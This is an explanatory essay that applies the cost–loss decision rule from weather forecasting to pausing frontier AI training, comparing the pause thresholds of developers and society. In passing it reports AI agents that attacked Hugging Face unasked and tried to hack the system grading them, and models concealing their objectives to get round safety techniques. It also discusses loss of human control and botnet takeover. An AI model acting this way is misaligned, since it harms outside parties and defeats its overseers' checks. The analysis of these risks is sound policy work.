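# Divergent cost–loss ratios of AI developers, governments and the public

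## How a cost–loss ratio sets the point at which to pause

A cost–loss ratio is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of disaster is higher than this ratio. A grower who can spend $5 to protect $100 worth of fruit from frost has a ratio of 0.05, and should spend the money whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. Meteorologists developed the idea to help people act on uncertain forecasts, but it applies to any choice between a certain expense now and a possible larger loss later.

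Artificial intelligence (AI) now poses a choice of this kind. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems, and people inside the leading companies worry that humans could lose control of the process. One precaution is to pause the training of more capable models while existing models stay in use. Developers, governments and the public face the same danger, but the cost of a pause and the loss from a catastrophe differ for each of them, so they have reason to want a pause at different probabilities of catastrophe.

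### The rule in weather forecasting

The meteorologist Daniel Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, credits the modern form of the cost–loss model to a 1950 paper by Thompson, and finds similar reasoning about yes/no forecasts in papers by Ångström and Bilham from 1922. In the model, a person decides whether to protect against a bad event that may or may not happen. Protection costs C and, in the simplest version, prevents the whole loss L.

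| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the event. Protecting against it costs C whether or not it happens. Going unprotected costs L if it happens and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is p × L. Protecting has the lower expected cost when C is less than p × L, so the rule is to act when p is greater than C/L. If C is at least as large as L, no probability justifies the precaution.

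Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, apply this rule to a regional governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. The loss includes human suffering, so the rule works only if the governor is willing to put a number on it. If evacuation costs a tenth of the loss the hurricane would cause, the governor should order it at any probability above 10%. Close to that threshold, about nine evacuations in ten will turn out to have been unnecessary, but they are still correct decisions because the same rule gets people out of the city when the hurricane does hit.

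People with different ratios should act differently on the same forecast, even if they all trust it completely. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists some ratios that other researchers estimated for real trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If each of these users faces a 10% chance of the weather they fear, the raisin grower and the orchard owner should protect their crops, and the road authority should not grit.

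A forecaster who announces only "bad weather" or "no bad weather" therefore chooses a warning threshold for the whole audience, and that threshold suits only users whose cost–loss ratio equals it. Wilks illustrates this with made-up forecasts in which bad weather comes 30% of the time. Following a forecaster who warns at 50% or above would cost the grower with $5 of protection and $100 of fruit an average of $10.30 per occasion. Protecting every time would cost $5, and acting on the probabilities at the grower's own threshold would cost an average of $3.55. Wilks credits Thompson (1952) with the general result that any imperfect yes/no forecast leaves some users worse off than if they had relied on the event's long-run frequency, and Murphy (1977) with showing that probabilities keep their advantage even when they are somewhat inaccurate.

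When a developer announces that the risk of its next model is acceptable, that judgment depends on both its estimate of the danger and its own cost–loss ratio. A listener cannot tell from the announcement whether the developer thinks harm is unlikely or just has a high threshold for pausing.

Warning other people is also harder than deciding for oneself, because they may not comply. Roulston and Smith model this problem in *The boy who cried wolf*. In their simplest case, compliance rises in step with the probability threshold at which the forecaster warns, and the best threshold is about 58%, even for people whose losses far exceed their costs. Britain's severe weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings. A body that called for AI pauses without the power to enforce them would face the same difficulty, since each false alarm would make people more likely to ignore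 the next call.

### The forecast, the precaution and the catastrophe in AI

In the AI version of the problem, the forecast is evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress compounds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and states that the company had not reached that point. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), was using the term more loosely, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry.

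Several of Anthropic's June measurements bear on how far along the process is. The length of task that AI models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven months earlier. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued the wrong approach and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Choosing only moments when the human had gone wrong favors the models, and Anthropic cautions against reading the test as a direct comparison. The critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Futurism, saw in the whole body of evidence "just faster coding — entirely under human control". The forecast is therefore a matter of degree, as a weather forecast is.

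Self-improvement is a warning sign, not the disaster itself. Anthropic worries that small faults in how models pursue goals could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and divides the danger into two parts. The first comes from using a model of a given ability and builds up month by month. The second comes from each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger of new steps while it lasts, but the danger from models already in use continues.

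A pause halts the growth of AI capability, while pacing slows it so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argues for pacing and rejects a halt. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then seeking an international deal.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that a pause costs the world $1 trillion in delayed products, lost income and postponed discoveries, and that an AI catastrophe would cost it $100 trillion. The cost–loss ratio is 1/100, so the world as a whole should want a pause whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. This is the social threshold, which counts all costs and losses, whoever bears them. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss is $5 trillion, five times the cost of pausing. At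 0.5%, it is $500 billion, half the cost of pausing, so the world should carry on. At exactly 1%, a hundred pauses would cost $100 trillion and avert one catastrophe on average, so the world would break even.

The probability has to refer to a definite period. Gan calculates that a risk of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. The AI Futures Project has given 1% a month per company as an example of a legal cap on risk. On the invented figures, a single company running at that cap for a year would expose the world to a risk about eleven times the social threshold.

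### The threshold for one party

The 1% figure depends on two simplifications: one decision-maker carries every cost and every loss, and the pause removes the whole danger. Neither is true of any real company or government. The general form for one party is

pause when p > c / (e × l)

where

- c is what the pause costs that party;
- l is what the catastrophe would cost that party;
- e is the effectiveness of the pause, the fraction of the probability of catastrophe that this party's pause would remove. It is 1 if the pause removes all of it and 0 if the danger stays as it was.

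A party that does not pause expects to lose p × l, the probability of harm times the resulting loss. A party that pauses bears the cost c and prevents only a share e of that expected loss, so it expects to lose c + (1 − e) × p × l. Pausing has the lower expected loss when c is less than e × p × l, which means when p is greater than c / (e × l). Richardson reaches the same result for weather precautions that are only partly effective, where the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can prevent.

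A developer's c includes customers who leave for a rival, and its l is limited to its own ruin, so its private threshold can lie far above the social one. Even when c and l are the same, the two thresholds can differ because of effectiveness, e. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a scenario in which racing has an 80% probability of ending in catastrophe. A pause by the leader alone reduces that to 29%, and a 24-month pause that all sides observe reduces it to 6.7%. The leader's lone pause removes about 64% of the risk, and the mutual pause about 92%. These figures come from a model tuned to chosen levels of risk, not from observation, but they show how e follows from a scenario. The table holds c at $1 trillion and l at $100 trillion and changes only e.

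| Pause | e | Pause threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the whole danger | 1 | 1% |
| Mutual pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* | 0.92 | 1.1% |
| Leader's lone pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* | 0.64 | 1.6% |
| Removes a tenth of the danger | 0.1 | 10% |
| Removes a two-hundredth of the danger | 0.005 | none (200%) |

In the last row even a certain catastrophe would not justify the pause, because the pause would do almost nothing about it.

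How much a pause reduces the risk depends on what people do with the time. Training resumes when a pause ends, and the danger of each new step returns with it, so a pause that only postpones those steps has an e close to zero, however long it lasts. Gan's central point is that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan's main scenario adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, a policy of putting all computing power into safety research first and then resuming development leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, so e is about 0.89, but only if safety research is at least as productive as an assumed lower bound. Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much safety research reduces the risk. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of it could reduce the risk greatly. Lifland thinks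 that making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, e is lower for any short pause, and c is higher for one long enough to work.

### Where the model strains

Setting the threshold requires putting the cost of pausing and the loss it might prevent on one scale. Gan chooses not to do this, and reports separately that the policy that cuts the risk to 8% also costs customers 13% of five years' worth of AI services. Richardson describes a way to compare the two without using money. A person names the best and worst outcomes, then says how high a chance of the worst they would accept before preferring to bear the cost of the precaution. That chance is their threshold. The method suits one person deciding alone, but it doesn't settle which threshold to use for a whole world of people who would name different ones.

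The rule minimises average expense over many repeated decisions, but an irreversible catastrophe allows no repeats. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, notes that an operator with limited capital who wants to avoid a ruinous run of losses should protect more often than the simple rule recommends. The same reasoning would lower the social threshold below 1%.

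The two-by-two table represents a single decision that cannot be revised later. Wilks describes a builder who can instead put off pouring concrete and look at the next day's forecast. A mistaken pause does less harm if people can lift it, since they can then restart training but could not restore a lost civilisation. If a rival used the pause to take a permanent lead, though, lifting it would not undo the harm, and c would have to include that harm. Anthropic adds that a credible pause needs specified triggers, conditions for lifting it and an adjudicator.

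Finally, using the threshold requires an estimate of p. Weather forecasters earned trust in their probabilities by checking them against outcomes. Wilks cites about 12,000 American rain forecasts from half of 1980, enough to check each stated probability to within a few percentage points. Before such checks existed, the meteorologist Edward Epstein took a 50% forecast to mean anything from 20% to 80%. AI catastrophe has no record to check against, so the 75% and 80% in the scenarios above are judgements. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the threshold. A party with a 1% threshold would pause whether the true figure was 5% or 75%, and would have a reason to carry on only if it put the figure below 1%. A party with a 50% threshold would carry on at 5% but pause at 75%.

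## Why a developer's pause threshold can exceed society's

Whether a developer's threshold is closer to 1% or 50% depends on how much of the cost of a pause and how much of the loss from a catastrophe the developer would bear. Economists expect a firm to take too little care when other people would suffer most of the harm. For a pause, that holds only if the firm bears a larger share of the cost than of the loss.

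### The ratio of shares

A pause costs everyone together C and costs the developer c, so the developer's share of the cost is c/C. Its share of the loss is l/L. Dividing the developer's threshold, c / (e × l), by society's threshold for the same pause, C / (e × L), cancels e and leaves the ratio of the two shares:

private threshold = social threshold × (share of the cost borne) / (share of the loss borne)

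A firm that bore a tenth of the cost and a tenth of the loss would pause at the same threshold as society, even though nine-tenths of the loss fell on other people. A firm that bore 5% of the cost and 10% of the loss would pause at half the social threshold, which is too early from society's point of view. Externalised loss, the part that falls on others, raises a developer's threshold above society's only when the developer bears a larger share of the cost than of the loss.

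In the running example, with its invented figures, a pause costs the world $1 trillion and a catastrophe costs it $100 trillion. Suppose the developer is worth $1.75 trillion and would lose $0.2 trillion by pausing. It can lose at most its own value in a catastrophe, because shareholders do not normally have to pay for damage beyond what they invested. It therefore bears 20% of the cost of a pause but only 1.75% of the loss from a catastrophe. This makes its pause threshold about 11.4 times society's (20 ÷ 1.75), or 11.4% compared with 1%.

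At a 5% probability of catastrophe, the world should want a pause. But pausing would cost the firm $200 billion to avert an expected loss of $87.5 billion, so a firm acting in its own interest would continue.

Those figures assume that the firm's pause removes all of the danger, but it removes only part if other developers continue. The table holds costs and losses fixed and varies e. One of the values is 0.64, which *Agreements Have a Clock* implies for a lone pause by the leader.

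| Share of the danger the pause removes | Firm's threshold | Society's threshold for the same pause |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.4% | 1% |
| 64% | 18% | 1.6% |
| A quarter | 46% | 4% |
| A tenth | none (114%) | 10% |

In the last row, the firm never pauses, even if it is certain that catastrophe is coming. This happens whenever e is below 0.114, because pausing would then cost the firm $0.2 trillion and save less than $0.2 trillion of its own value. If ten equal developers each contributed a tenth of the danger, none would have a selfish reason to pause alone. Society should still want any one of them to pause once the probability of catastrophe passed 10%, and probably much sooner, because a lone pause costs the world less than $1 trillion.

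### Business stealing and uncaptured benefits

Only part of the firm's $0.2 trillion cost is also a cost to society. When a developer stops improving its models, some customers go without better AI, and the profit on those sales disappears. Others switch to a rival, which gains the profit the developer loses. Economists call this transfer business stealing, and it makes the private cost of a pause larger than its social cost.

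Suppose that $0.15 trillion of the firm's loss is profit that moves to rivals, $0.05 trillion is profit that nobody earns, and customers get $0.1 trillion less value because they wait or settle for a less suitable product. The lone pause then costs the world $0.15 trillion, far below the $1 trillion in the table, because the rest of the industry keeps releasing new models. The firm's own loss is 133% of the social cost. If the pause removes a quarter of the danger, society's threshold is a probability of 0.6% and the firm's is still 46%, so the gap is now 76-fold.

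Without business stealing, pausing would cost the firm only $0.05 trillion, and its threshold for a pause that removed all of the danger would be 2.9%. On these figures, three-quarters of its 11.4% threshold is due to the customers it would lose to rivals.

The benefits of AI to other people have the opposite effect. Customers usually get more out of a product than they pay for it. A programmer who paid $200 a month for a model that saved forty hours of work would keep most of the gain. Some of the benefit also goes to people who buy cheaper software or patients who get a drug sooner. A developer that considers only its own profit leaves out of its c the benefits that others would lose during a pause, which makes it too willing to pause.

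The two effects could in principle cancel. A firm that bears 1.75% of the loss would have the same threshold as society if it also bore 1.75% of the cost of pausing, which is $17.5 billion out of $1 trillion. If pausing cost it less than that, its threshold would be lower than society's. A self-interested developer can therefore be too cautious, and people who worry that a pause would waste enormous benefits have a sound economic reason to consider this possibility.

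The argument that uncaptured benefits make a firm more cautious than society weakens as the catastrophe gets larger, because the firm can lose no more than its own value while the world's loss keeps growing. If the world stood to lose $1,000 trillion, the firm's share of that loss would be 0.175%. The firm would then be more cautious than society only if it bore less than $1.75 billion of the cost of a pause that cost the world $1 trillion. Uncaptured benefits could easily outweigh externalised harm for an AI product that occasionally gives bad advice, but they are much less likely to do so for an AI system that might escape human control.

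### What the economic models find

The formal literature concentrates on the loss side of the ratio. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that chooses its algorithm's novelty, meaning how far it departs from existing algorithms. Greater novelty makes the algorithm more useful, but it also costs more to develop and makes the harm to everybody more uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, nobody learns how large the harm is until after release, and the developer cannot withdraw the algorithm. The developer suffers the same harm as a single household.

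The developer adds novelty until the last step brings in just enough revenue to cover its development cost and the extra harm to the developer itself. With N households, and with u′, v′ and f′ standing for the extra usefulness, expected harm and development cost of one more unit of novelty, it stops where

(u′ − v′) × N² = f′

A planner who cares about everyone stops where

(u′ − (N + 1) × v′) × N² = f′

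The planner counts the harm N + 1 times, once for each household and once for the developer. It counts the usefulness as the developer does, because the developer is a monopolist and charges each household the algorithm's full value. The planner therefore stops at a lower level of novelty than the developer. This is the closest result in these models to a pause threshold, since it concerns how far to go beyond existing systems.

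Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in a later version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider when a developer would release an algorithm that already exists. The developer releases it if the price covers χ times the expected harm, where χ is 1 if the harm affects the developer as much as it affects a household, and 0 if the developer escapes it. The planner releases it only if the price covers (N + χ) times the same expected harm.

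This is a special case of the ratio of shares. The developer bears the whole cost of holding the algorithm back, because it would have captured the whole value. It bears only χ/(N + χ) of the harm, so its threshold is (N + χ)/χ times the planner's. With a million households (N = 1,000,000) and χ = 1, the developer tolerates 1,000,001 times as much expected harm as the planner. With χ = 0, it has no threshold and releases anything people will pay for.

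The developer and the planner disagree only when expected harm falls in a middle range. Both release an algorithm with very little expected harm, and both withdraw one so damaging that a single household's share of the harm exceeds the price. The running example follows the same pattern. If a pause would remove the whole danger, neither the firm nor the world has reason to pause at a 0.5% risk, both do at 20%, and only the world does at 5%.

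Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society. Optimism lowers a developer's estimate of p without changing its cost–loss ratio, but it also makes the developer slower to pause. If the firm in the running example thought catastrophe half as likely as everyone else did, it would pause only once everyone else's estimate reached 23%. The assumption seems plausible, since people who think a technology very dangerous are less likely to build it, though some staff at AI developers hold high estimates and build it anyway.

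Self-interest produces some caution in the model. When the harm is very uncertain, a developer that would bear part of it tries the algorithm on a limited group first to help decide whether to sell it more widely. It uses a larger group than the planner would, because other people bear most of the risk of the trial. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the work, many economists found it implausible that a firm would restrict its own product to learn about social risks. In April 2026 Anthropic did so with its Claude Mythos model, in a restricted release called Project Glasswing. This suggests that a company's pause threshold is finite, though one case is not enough to show where it lies.

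Firms can also adopt a new technology too quickly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster seems. If one does come, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and accelerate once the danger looks remote. Firms in the model keep everything they produce but count only part of the damage, so they switch too early.

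Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example assumes a 20% chance that a new technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch away from it. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, the best path for society reaches full adoption after about 43 years. If each firm bears only the square root of the social damage, which is all of it in the least harmful sector and 45% of it in the most harmful, firms reach full adoption after about 30 years. If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption takes about 59 years on society's best path and 40 on the path firms choose.

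In most cases of the model, a faster-improving technology should also be adopted more slowly. Damage in the model grows with capability, so rapid progress makes a disaster worse, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the gains still to come. Firms in the model also slow down, because their own damages grow with capability. A real developer has less reason to slow down, since its loss cannot exceed its own value. If AI progress became self-accelerating, L could grow much faster than l, and the gap between the two thresholds would widen when a pause mattered most.

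Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. If the harm from some use of AI falls almost entirely on outsiders, the firms in that sector have little reason to wait, so the most dangerous uses can come first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for the platforms.

All of these results assume that the firm captures the full value of what it makes. That sets its share of the cost at 100% and leaves out the uncaptured benefits that would make a real firm more willing to stop. Relaxing the assumption barely changes the Guerreiro result. If the developer kept only a fraction k of the value, it would be more cautious than the planner only when k was below χ/(N + χ), which is about one in a million with a million households and χ equal to 1. The conclusion is much more sensitive to the assumption when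 the developer bears a sizeable share of the harm, as the firm in the running example would if the catastrophe were ten or twenty times smaller.

The economic models also leave out business stealing, since each has a single developer or one representative firm per sector. Adding rivals would raise the developer's private cost of pausing and widen the gap between its threshold and society's. The models cover the release and adoption of AI, but not harm that an AI system causes inside the company training it, before anyone has bought it. I expect the same reasoning to apply there, because the harm would still fall mostly on outsiders, but none of these papers covers that case.

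Firms have a reason to hold back when they bear the loss themselves. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security, and that pays for its own breaches. It uses less AI than it would if breaches did not exist. When breaches are expensive and its controls are weak, better AI can even lead it to use less, because a more capable system with wide access does more damage if an attacker takes it over. If breaches also hurt outsiders, society should want restraint in a wider range of cases than the company does. In practice, bearing the loss does not guarantee that companies are careful. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than the agents needed.

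### Who is exposed and who can act

The models assume that developers bear a small share of the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of a closely related question, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each risk, they scored from 1 to 5 how vulnerable different parties were and how responsible each was for dealing with it.

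AI users and other affected people had median vulnerability scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Developers typically scored 3 to 4, mainly because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for responsibility, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, while affected members of the public scored 2 to 3.

In this study, responsibility covered a party's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. The last two resemble effectiveness, e. The experts were in effect describing developers with a high e and a moderate l, and a public with a high l and almost no e. Saeri and colleagues draw the same conclusion about incentives, that slowing down for safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage while most of the benefit goes to other people.

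The scores cannot show how large the gap is. A 3 against a 5 does not mean that a developer bears three-fifths of the loss, and the same scores could reflect an 11-fold gap in thresholds or a twofold one. The experts also reached consensus on only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings, compared with 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ones. Many of the developers' scores, which matter most for a private threshold, fall in that middle range. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

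The experts' estimate can't be compared directly with the 11.4% threshold in the running example, because the two refer to different events. Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years, but their definition of catastrophe began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The example assumes a loss of $100 trillion, a thousand times as much. A $1 trillion pause would not be worth its cost to avert a $100 billion loss, even if that loss were certain.

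### The developers' own lives

A developer's l should include more than the value of the company, because its executives would die along with everyone else. Many people find the economists' argument unconvincing for this reason, since the executives seem to have every reason to be careful. How much more l should include still has to be worked out.

If ten people run the firm in the running example and each values their own life at $10 billion, including their lives raises l from $1.75 trillion to $1.85 trillion. This lowers the firm's threshold from 11.4% to 10.8%.

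That calculation treats the company as the decision-maker, but a founder might decide as an individual. Suppose the founder owns 2% of the firm, a stake worth $35 billion, and a pause would reduce its value by $4 billion. If the founder values life as much as the whole stake, the combined loss of both would be $70 billion, and the threshold is 4/70, or 5.7%. For the threshold to fall to 1%, the combined loss would have to be worth $400 billion.

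Comparing only money understates the objection, however. A founder whose fortune falls from $35 billion to $31 billion will live much as before, while one who dies loses everything. Many founders might accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying to keep the $4 billion. For a pause that removed the whole danger, such a founder's threshold would be at most 0.1%, below the 1% that the example gives for society, so the objection succeeds on those figures.

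It succeeds because the example puts a low value on everyone else's life. A loss of $100 trillion comes to $12,500 for each of about 8 billion people. If the catastrophe would kill them all and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $80,000 trillion, and the social threshold for a $1 trillion pause falls from 1% to about 0.00125%. The founder's 0.1% is 80 times higher. A pause would also cause deaths if it delayed new medicines, which would raise C, but the social threshold would return to 1% only if the pause caused 80 million deaths. Counting lives lowers society's threshold much further than the founder's, because society has 8 billion lives at stake and the founder has one.

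Guerreiro and colleagues make the same point by setting χ to 1, so that the developer shares the harm. This developer will refuse to release a system that is harmful enough, which a developer with χ equal to 0 never does. But a developer that shares the harm still counts only its own exposure, while the planner counts the harm N + 1 times.

The threshold also depends on how much of the danger a pause would remove. If a founder's lone pause removes a tenth of it, the 0.1% threshold rises to 1%. A founder who thinks rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway has little to gain by stopping.

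Fear for their own lives also gives the people in charge a reason to pause only when a catastrophe could kill them. A disaster that killed a million people chosen at random would have a one in 8,000 chance of killing any particular founder. If the founder valued their life at $10 billion, that risk would add $1.25 million to l. Mass unemployment, or a gradual loss of political control to whoever owns the most powerful systems, might not threaten the founder at all.

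Concern for other people can lower a developer's threshold further. Suppose the firm in the running example gave everyone else's costs and losses a tenth of the weight it gives its own. Its cost of pausing would rise from $0.2 trillion to $0.28 trillion and its loss from $1.75 trillion to $11.6 trillion, so its threshold would be 2.4%, close to society's 1%. Even a weight of one-hundredth would lower the threshold to 7.6%, a larger reduction than counting the lives of ten executives produced. The ratio of shares assumes that a developer counts only its own costs and losses. A fairly small amount of altruism would close much of the gap between its threshold and society's, provided that the altruism survived pressure from investors and rivals.

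## What the developers say: slow down only together

The leaders of four of the biggest AI developers said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the fullest case. He wants companies and countries to slow together and opposes a halt by any one of them. This position is unsurprising, since a shared pause would spare a developer the business it would lose to rivals by pausing alone.

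### Why Amodei wants time now, and why he won't stop alone

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals people intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can observe and learn from, which is why he expects an extra year or two of safety research to achieve so much. In terms of the pause rule, he thinks e, the share of the danger a pause would remove, has risen since 2023.

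Amodei's estimate of the danger has risen too. Since about the summer of 2026, AI progress has been much faster, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation of models. He was also alarmed when a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is less than the invented $1 trillion cost of a global pause in the running example, so a botnet alone would not justify a pause. His argument depends on the damage growing well beyond that as models improve, which he expects if developers do not add safeguards.

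His plan has three steps, and each needs more cooperation than the one before. First, Anthropic committed on its own to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek a deal with authoritarian governments, with ways to check compliance.

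Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers this time without their losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. The commercial part of that claim fits the running example. If every developer pauses, the firm loses $0.05 trillion instead of $0.2 trillion, and the pause removes 92% of the danger instead of 64%, using the figures from *Agreements Have a Clock*. The firm's pause threshold falls from 18% to about 3%. A developer that put the probability of catastrophe at 10% would therefore be consistent in supporting a joint pause and refusing to pause alone.

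In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons, each concerning a different term of the rule. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which would lower e. The benefits of AI are large, which raises c, the cost of pausing. And he believes that careful developers can build AI safely, which keeps p, the probability of catastrophe, within their control.

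Amodei also thinks that Anthropic makes its rivals safer by competing with them, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic would lose some of this influence by stopping. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can exert some of the same influence from behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, uses both admissions against him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that the safety standards it spreads are still badly inadequate. Amodei's evidence from recruitment also concerns safety practices, so it does little to show whether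 Anthropic's example makes anyone go more slowly.

Roger Dearnaley used numbers to illustrate the argument against stopping alone, in a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there quickly, but only a 60% chance if another company in the race does. By stopping, Anthropic would raise the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. Its pause would have an e of −1, because it would add as much danger as there was to begin with. When e is negative, no probability of catastrophe justifies a pause, however little it costs. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader's lone pause removes 64% of the danger, so the two sources disagree about whether stopping alone helps or harms.

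Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The pause rule does not explain this promise. If every developer were certain to fail, it would no longer matter which one built AI first, so Anthropic's pause would have an e of zero instead of −1. A company that cared only about results would still have no reason to stop. The promise makes sense if Anthropic refuses on principle to build something it expects to be catastrophic, or if it thinks that stopping would persuade others to stop too.

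### Support from rivals, and the condition about China

Amodei published his first essay on the morning of 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

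Until everyone slows down, a company gives up very little by agreeing that everyone should. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Other critics focused on who would gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks that the language of pacing "functions like a moat". A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would protect the leader, whose c could even be negative, whereas a cap on only the most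 advanced company would let rivals catch up, so the leader's c would be high. The critics therefore have good reason to look closely at the design of any limit. But a leader that sincerely feared a catastrophe would make the same proposal, so we cannot infer Amodei's motives from it. The demand also predates his proposal. The think tank IFP notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

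Amodei had already raised the problem of China in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. He called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down alone "absolutely correct", and expected both countries to keep going unless they saw very strong evidence of danger. In his September essay, he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that on 6 December he went further and opposed any pause by the American industry that was not part of a global one including China. The chances of China joining were "very low", he wrote, "but we should try". Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he would also require a pause to be verifiable. He thinks a global slowdown is more realistic, with democracies constraining China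 through security measures and export controls while China limits its own AI out of concern for the Communist Party's hold on power.

His own figures make a slowdown by democracies alone look too short. In the November essay, which StanislavKrym quotes, he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Using the whole lead would gain them at most a year, the bottom of the range he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who expects the work to take far longer, concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary.

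The lead might last longer if China's progress depends partly on America's. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that coordinated pacing by American labs would probably also slow the open models that developers elsewhere release. The essay describes this as speculation without much empirical support, but if it is true, Amodei's claim that pacing need not end the American lead is much easier to defend.

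### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. Its filing, which has to list the risks to the business, includes the possibility that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that risks take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also says that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it harder to measure their alignment. It doubts that the insurance industry could cover a catastrophic incident.

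Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as playing the danger down. He says that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both readings can be right. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every danger, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do about it. Anthropic's statements to investors about its plans are more useful evidence.

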